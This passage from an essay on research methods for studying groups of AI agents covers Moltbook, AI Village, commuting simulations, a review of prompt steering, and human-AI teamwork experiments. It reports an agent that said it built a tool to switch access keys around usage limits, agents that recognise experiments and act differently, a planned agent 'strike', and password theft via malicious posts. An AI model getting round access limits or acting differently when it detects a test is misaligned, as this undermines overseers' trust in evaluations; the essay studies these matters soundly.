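Lewis infers that eudaemon_0 saved the idea in its memory files, but nobody has published those files. Alexander suggests that the owner's messaging app may have kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in the agent's prompt, which would also explain why it brought up *ikhlas* so obsessively. In either case, the idea passed from one agent to another, but it's less clear that eudaemon_0 chose to keep it.

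There are also a few signs that agents acted on what they read. Six minutes after another account claimed that eudaemon_0 had merged with it, eudaemon_0 posted a denial and told others to check who had written a post before believing it. void_watcher agreed to develop another agent's suggested addition to Moltspeak for the next version, but void_watcher's account stopped posting on 2 February and the new version never appeared. Ronin, which ran a community for builders, complained about limits on its access to a model and said it had built a tool to switch between access keys. The tool would be a practical response to those limits, but the only evidence for it is Ronin's own report.

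### Evidence of a real exchange

Alexander proposes judging Moltbook by whether its posts have real causes and real effects. If an agent complains about working on a cryptocurrency site, he would check whether it is really working on one and whether it chooses a different project when it next has the choice. If a religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, he would check whether its followers stop using them in their ordinary work. He found very little that passed. One agent thanked another for a better way of working and said it "used to spend weeks" debating designs, although Moltbook's agents had existed for only a few weeks. A more convincing case was an offer of $1 in cryptocurrency for reviewing a product, which at least one agent seems to have completed and collected.

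Changes to Moltbook's instructions provide only weak evidence that agents act on what they read. In mid-February, the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the general community, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that such posts fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the decline came from a drop in overall posting. New agents' activity fell by 88% after the site limited what they could do on their first day, but an agent that hits a limit has to stop whether or not it has read the rule.

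A better test could use advice from eudaemon_0, which recommended that agents read Moltbook through a helper agent with no access to passwords, so that a malicious post couldn't steal them. The site could show this advice to a random half of a group of agents whose owners had agreed to share their logs and instructions. If more agents in that half than in the other half set up such a helper without their owners asking, the advice would have changed what they did. Checking again a few weeks later would show whether the change lasted after the advice had left their context windows.

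## How to separate the agents' behaviour from the design and the humans

Showing eudaemon_0's advice to a random half of a group of agents would be an experiment in the strict sense. Few of the projects described so far included such an experiment. Researchers have relied mostly on logs, staged attacks and single simulations, which support weaker claims.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What the researcher does | What it can establish | Example |
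|---|---|---|---|
| Field observation | Follows a live setting through its logs | That something happened, and often the steps that led to it | AI Village |
| Adversarial case study | Tries to make the agents fail | That a weakness exists | *Agents of Chaos* |
| Natural comparison | Compares groups that already differ | That a difference and an outcome go together | Chirper.ai agents with and without a backstory |
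| Repeated simulation | Runs one closed world many times, sometimes changing one thing | How often something happens in that world, and what the change causes | The 50-agent world that ran ten times |
| Randomised experiment | Lets chance decide which people or groups get which treatment | What the treatment causes among participants like these | The mixed markets in Project Deal |

Kozobarich calls the AI Village closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. In one episode, the agents had a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world. One agent suggested a scavenger hunt and the others kept adding to it. Five minutes later the plan included time capsules around the world and an opening that followed the sun across 24 time zones. She cites a similar case from the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words. So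 agents can inflate a plan together, and the Village's log shows that they did it through additions that each made sense given the one before. But we can't estimate from these cases how often this happens, because nobody counted the plans that stayed small.

An adversarial study has the same gap, because people keep trying new approaches until one works. If a trick works 1% of the time, twenty researchers making 15 attempts each have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. They would almost certainly also see a success if it worked half the time, so one success is weak evidence of how often the trick works.

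A natural comparison includes cases with and without the feature being studied, but nobody assigns that feature at random. For example, Hashemi and Macy could compare Chirper.ai agents with and without a backstory, but the agents without one may have differed in other ways, such as when they joined.

Repeated simulation can isolate a cause. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents on a small GPT model commute every day by one of two identical roads:

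travel time in minutes = 20 + 80 × share of commuters on that road

If the agents split evenly between the roads, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. In one condition, a daily bulletin named the road that had been less crowded the day before. In another, it also warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road. Each condition had ten runs of 60 rounds, with matching starting points.

The median travel time rose from 64 minutes without the warning to 95 minutes with it, when about 96% of agents crowded onto one road. When 47 agents used one road and 3 the other, an agent on the crowded road would have cut its travel time from 95.2 to 26.4 minutes if it alone had switched, but hardly any did.

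Travel time rose in all ten pairs of runs. If the warning had no effect, travel time would change in the same direction in all ten pairs only about once in 500 tries. Since the two conditions differed by one sentence, that sentence caused the crowding. It is less certain how far this applies to other agents. Claude and Gemini agents also became less willing to take the recommended road, but they didn't stick to the other one.

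### How much a single run can tell

A simulation with many agents can look like a large sample when it isn't. Agents in one run read the same messages and often share a model, so their outcomes tend to go together. The effective number of independent agents is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of agents and r is the correlation between any two agents' outcomes. r is 0 if one agent's outcome gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always match. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8. Adding agents to the same run hardly helps, because even 1,000 agents with that correlation give only as much information as about 2 independent agents. Ten separate runs of ten agents give as much as about 18.

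Claims about a whole group, such as whether a town collapses, have a sample of one per run. Suppose such towns collapse with probability p. The chance that n towns in a row all survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest collapse rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a collapse | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
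| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

By the same reasoning, one run that collapses is compatible with a collapse rate as low as 5%. The single published runs in *Emergence World* are therefore weak evidence about collapse rates on their own.

These formulas treat runs as independent draws from one set-up. Fifty-nine runs with one model can estimate that model's collapse rate precisely, but the estimate may be wrong for the next model.

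### Taking the people out

To find out how much humans steered a group of agents, a researcher first needs a record of everything the humans did, including messages, prompt changes, repairs, approvals and restarts. The researcher can then restore the system to the moment before a human message, leave the message out, and let the agents continue. Deleting the message from the old transcript isn't enough, because the later replies would still be responses to it.

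For example, someone could restart the AI Village conversation that led to the event in the park, 20 times with the organisers' hint that a story was unambitious and 20 times without it. If the agents chose an event in 15 runs with the hint and 3 without, the hint had a large effect. If they chose one in 15 runs with the hint and 14 without, they would probably have chosen an event without the hint too.

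This works only for the parts of a setting that a researcher can restore. A charity that has answered an agent's email can't answer it again as if for the first time. On Moltbook, researchers didn't even have the owners' instructions, so Li had to rely on posting times. These are a poor substitute for a log because, as Lewis notes, an automated agent can post irregularly when somebody closes a laptop or the owner runs out of tokens.

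### Prompts that suggest the result

Researchers can also steer agents before a run begins. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a systematic review with a new version in September 2026, looked for this in 576 simulations from 350 papers. Its name is an acronym for six requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
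| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep something from earlier rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

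The percentages leave out simulations whose papers gave too little information. Only 14 of the 576 met all six requirements.

To check for minimal control, the reviewers gave six language models each simulation's prompts and stated goal, and asked whether the prompts contained unnecessary steering. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. The review's summary says these prompts "pre-determined the outcome", but a model's opinion of the wording can't support a claim that strong. The results also depended heavily on the model, with GPT-5.6 flagging 72% of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 only 27%. Agreement with human judges was moderate, partly because the models often flagged ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

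Rerunning an experiment with neutral wording is a better test, and the reviewers did this for a simulation of fake news. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, which means favouring information that fits their existing beliefs. With that instruction, 56% of agents believed the false story at the end, compared with 33% without it.

Any change to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour, so the reviewers also reworded both versions without changing their meaning. A gap of 16 percentage points remained. The instruction therefore accounts for much of the spread of belief, but a third of the agents still believed the story without it.

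In another rerun, 15 agents passed a message along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. The original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible, and the message stayed close to the starting version. Without that request, the message lost its meaning faster. The reviewers detected no difference between this second chain and one whose agents were told to be inaccurate, but the p-value of 0.079 is weak evidence that the two were the same.

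Ezaki and colleagues tested their result by rewording the warning. One alternative phrasing kept agents on the crowded road, while another had a weaker effect, with an average journey of 83 minutes. Using only one phrasing would have hidden this variation. All the agents, including those that never saw a warning, also had instructions to consider how others might react, so the comparison shows only what the warning added to that instruction.

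### Models that recognise the experiment

A neutral prompt can still describe an experiment that a model knows from its training data. The reviewers asked six current models to infer the purpose of each simulation from its instructions, and the models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. Classic games about cooperation and bargaining were the easiest to recognise. Open-ended agent societies, which are the closest to a simulated town, were among the hardest. The models failed to identify their purpose in 75% of cases, though there were only ten such simulations.

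The 65.2% measures how recognisable these experiments are to models from 2026. Many of the original agents ran on older models that may not have recognised the experiments. In the reviewers' pilot study of 39 papers, models from about a year earlier identified the purpose 50.8% of the time. The reviewers attribute the rise to increasing ability, but the two figures cover different sets of papers. A model that can name an experiment when asked also may not act on that knowledge while taking part.

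To test that, a researcher has to disguise the experiment and see whether the behaviour changes. The reviewers did this with a simulation of friendships and enmities. Sociologists call a group of three balanced if, for example, two friends share an enemy. In the original, agents saw everyone's relationships as labels, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. In the disguised version, agents had to infer who liked whom from conversation, and the share fell to 34.4%. Agents that saw the labels sometimes cited the sociological theory in their reasoning. In the disguised version, an agent with two friends who were enemies usually noticed the conflict and stayed friends with both.

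The disguise also made the task harder, so some of the fall could have come from agents misjudging who disliked whom. But when the reviewers changed each feature separately, interaction by itself made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose lowered the balanced share by 26 percentage points. This suggests that recognition was the main cause.

Results from the other two reruns were mixed:

- **Following the crowd.** Originally, an agent read how many others had chosen each answer. When it had to learn their opinions in a discussion, it changed its own answer less often, and in some versions the effect disappeared.
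- **Growth of a social network.** Originally, new agents saw how many friends everyone had, and a few agents became very popular. The same pattern appeared when agents got to know one another by talking.

The review's summary claims that collective effects "often vanish or reverse" under better conditions. In the five reruns, most effects shrank, one held, and the message chain came closest to a reversal. The reviewers also chose experiments that broke at least one of their rules, so the reruns can't show what share of the field would fail.

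A capable model may recognise an experiment despite its disguise. One alternative is to use a model trained only on old texts, because its training data shouldn't include experiments devised later. The reviewers mention several such models, including Talkie-13B.

*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its full set of requirements to claims about human society and excludes studies concerned only with what a particular group of machines does. OpenLife's results can therefore be interesting even if it doesn't resemble a human community. But if its researchers claim that a behaviour arose spontaneously, they still have to rule out the prompt as its source.

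### Chosen excerpts and moving targets

In a long log, striking messages will turn up by chance. If one in a thousand of the OpenLife agents' 10,500 Discord messages sounded like a declaration of independence, a reader could collect ten of them and make the group look rebellious. Publishing the full log lets others see how rare such messages are. Researchers can also help by stating in advance what they will count, because anyone who searches a large enough log freely will find some unusual pattern. Where privacy prevents publication, outsiders could check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

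When researchers rewrite a prompt during a run and the agents become livelier, as in OpenLife, the cause could be the new prompt, a model update or something that happened in the group that week. The safest approach is to freeze the model version, prompts and tools until the run ends.

If researchers have to change the agents' prompts, they can randomize the timing, for example by drawing a different starting date for each of six agents. If each agent became more active just after its own date, luck would be unlikely to explain it, because the dates could have been assigned in 720 different orders. But agents in one channel wake and influence each other, so running several separate groups and changing the prompt in a random half of them would give clearer evidence.

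In five new runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times at round 31. In that round, between 96% and 100% of agents chose the road that nearly all of them had been avoiding. Because the researchers had fixed the timing in advance and other runs continued without the change, there is little doubt that it caused the switch.

### Teams put together by chance

Researchers can run a simulation repeatedly, but they can't reset human participants, so experiments with people rely on random assignment instead. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, a good example of this approach, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned people in the United States to work with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Like a human partner, the agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate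 images, but only people could submit an advertisement. The analysis covered 2,234 people, 1,258 of whom had an AI partner.

People with an AI partner each submitted 50% more advertisements than people with a human partner. Their teams submitted fewer in total, about 5.8 advertisements compared with 7.6 for two people, who supplied twice as much human labour. Separate human raters scored the text from human–AI teams about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the images about 0.1 points lower. The human–AI teams' texts were also more alike. When about 2,000 of the advertisements ran on X, there was no significant overall difference in clicks or cost per click.

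Random assignment rules out the possibility that faster workers chose the AI. Ju and Aral also registered their plans in advance and measured the results outside the team. But nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the agent added to what one person would have done. Ju and Aral excluded 83 sessions, 14% of the human teams, because a partner dropped out, which an agent never does. Keeping only the human pairs in which both people stayed to the end may have made human teamwork look better than it was.

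The results are better supported than the explanation for them. In human–AI teams, people who wrote more about the task and less about personal matters produced better advertisements. But nobody assigned them a way of writing, so more capable people may have both written that way and produced better advertisements. Also, 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed that it was an AI, so the treatment included the effect of believing they were working with a machine.

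In a successor study published in *PNAS* in 2026, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) used prompts to give each agent a random personality, high or low on each of five standard traits. The largest effect was that raters scored advertisements 0.39 standard deviations lower when extraverted people worked with an agent prompted to be conscientious. The number of participants and the dates match the human–AI half of the earlier experiment, so this seems to be a further analysis of the same sessions, not an independent confirmation.

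Both analyses involve one person and one agent. Larger groups need a different unit of assignment because their members influence one another. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) assigned whole groups of three to be all human or to include a supportive or contrarian AI member. It recruited 224 students, but the sample size for comparing these conditions is 97 groups. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also included groups with one person and two agents, so researchers could vary the number of agents as well as their manner.

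*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) randomly assigned a person or an agent to each round of a word-guessing game, which kept the agents from always getting the early or easy rounds. Because later players saw earlier guesses, measuring the effect of mixing people and agents requires comparing whole games.

Runs with people also cost far more than runs without them. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, networks of agents, and networks with equal numbers of both. The agent-only condition ran 42 times. Judging by the number of calls to the model, the mixed condition amounted to only one run of the same size. The 42 runs can show how much results vary by chance in agent-only networks, but not in mixed ones.

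Ezaki and colleagues ran their road game with 240 people in 24 mixed groups. Groups with more agents used the roads more unevenly, and people learned to take the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, a difference that can't be seen in the group average of 71 minutes. The order in which people arrived makes it less certain that the mix itself caused these results.

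### Role-play or a lasting disposition

People can still dispute what a sound experiment has measured. An agent that founds a religion or distrusts strangers may be playing a role suggested by the text in its context, or it may have a disposition that persists when the situation and the story change.

The best argument for role-play comes from janus's simulator theory of how language models work. As Scott Alexander summarises it on Astral Codex Ten, everything a chatbot does is a kind of pretence, and even an answer about pasta comes from a model playing a helpful assistant. The reruns of the fake-news simulation fit this view. Agents that were given the instruction about confirmation bias repeated it word for word in their reasoning and believed the story. Without it, they often asked for independent verification instead, so their bias looks more like part of an assigned role than a stable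 trait.

The evidence for dispositions is behaviour that persists when the prompt or setting changes. Kozachek and Srivastava's idle models kept much the same ranking when their folder was empty, and agents in the 50-agent world took on much of another agent's character along with its memory. A single assigned role can't easily explain either result.

Alexander argues that the distinction between role-play and reality partly disappears once actions have consequences. He imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. Whether he is "really" a warlord no longer matters much to the town. As a test for agents, Alexander proposed a strike that three Moltbook agents had discussed for 1 March 2026, in which agents would switch to open-source models for a day. If even a small strike took place, he would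 be more inclined to regard Moltbook as real in the sense that interested him.

However, we can't tell from a behaviour's consequences alone whether it will continue. The GPT agents in the road game stayed on the crowded road for up to 100 rounds, even though this left them much worse off. They stayed because of a bulletin that they reread every round, not out of stubborn habit, and they stopped as soon as the bulletin changed.

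A test therefore has to remove the cue and leave the history. Take an agent that has learned from experience to check who sent a file, as OpenLife's agents did. Make 80 copies and divide them at random into four groups. Half keep the agent's records of past events, without any lines describing its character, and half get records of equal length from an agent that was never deceived. Within each half, some copies read a prompt casting them as a wary survivor, and the others read a plain description of an office job. Each then receives a useful file from an unknown sender during routine work. The three explanations predict different results:

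| Explanation | Own records, wary role | Own records, plain prompt | Other records, wary role | Other records, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Checks | Doesn't check | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Disposition from the agent's history | Checks | Checks | Doesn't check | Doesn't check |
| Disposition of the model | Checks | Checks | Checks | Checks |

Real results would probably reflect a mixture of the explanations, and the size of each difference would show how much each one contributes. Repeating the test after several weeks of ordinary work would show whether the tendency lasts. The agents also mustn't recognise the test, or they might check the sender because they think the researchers want them to.

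### A sound study of whether refusals spread

Act I's claim that one agent's refusals made others refuse is specific enough to test. Suppose researchers set up 40 separate chat rooms for two weeks, each with six agents and four people. In 20 rooms, chosen at random, one agent has instructions to refuse borderline requests. In the other 20, an agent on the same model has instructions to accept them. The other five agents in each room have no instructions about these requests, and the models, prompts and tools stay fixed throughout. All the rooms hold equally long conversations, so length can't explain a difference between the two groups.

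Every evening, the harness copies the five ordinary agents and gives each copy 50 harmless requests that cautious models sometimes refuse. Testing copies keeps these requests out of the shared conversation. Some copies keep the day's conversation and others have only their memory files, so the researchers can see whether a habit outlasts the messages that started it. Before the study, the researchers show the instructions to fresh copies of the model and ask what the study is testing. If most of them guess correctly, the instructions need rewriting.

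The main result is the average refusal rate in each room, which gives 40 data points. If these rates typically vary by 10 percentage points between rooms, 20 rooms per group would give the study about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points. Detecting a smaller difference would require more rooms, and adding agents to the existing ones would help little. Another 40 rooms without people, divided in the same way, would show whether refusals also spread when no human comments on them. The researchers should then repeat the study with a second family of models.

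The researchers would publish the plan before starting, and all the code and prompts afterwards. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that makes part of this easier. A researcher writes the whole procedure in one file, including the random assignment, the agents' prompts, the consent page and the logging rules, and other laboratories can inspect or rerun it. Ju and Aral co-founded the company that runs the platform. The sessions in their advertising experiment lasted 40 minutes, so a two-week study might still need its own software.

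The 160 people would have to give informed consent, which is harder when the study depends on what they believe. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration*, researchers told students that they would work with "two other online students" and revealed the AI afterwards. A study of refusals among agents doesn't need that deception. The consent page can say that the rooms contain AI agents, identify the agents' accounts, and disclose that the agents' instructions vary, but not how. It should also state what the study records, who will read it and what will become public. The researchers should explain the study in full at the end.

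People outside the rooms can't consent, so the harness should block email and public posting. Participants need to be able to leave at any time, and someone on call needs to be able to stop a room if an agent harasses a person or reveals their private information. If a participant withdraws their data, the researchers have to delete it from the agents' memory files as well as the chat log, because an agent may have copied the person's words into its notes. They should delete those notes even during the run, but this would change how the agent behaves, so they should decide in advance how to treat that room in the analysis.
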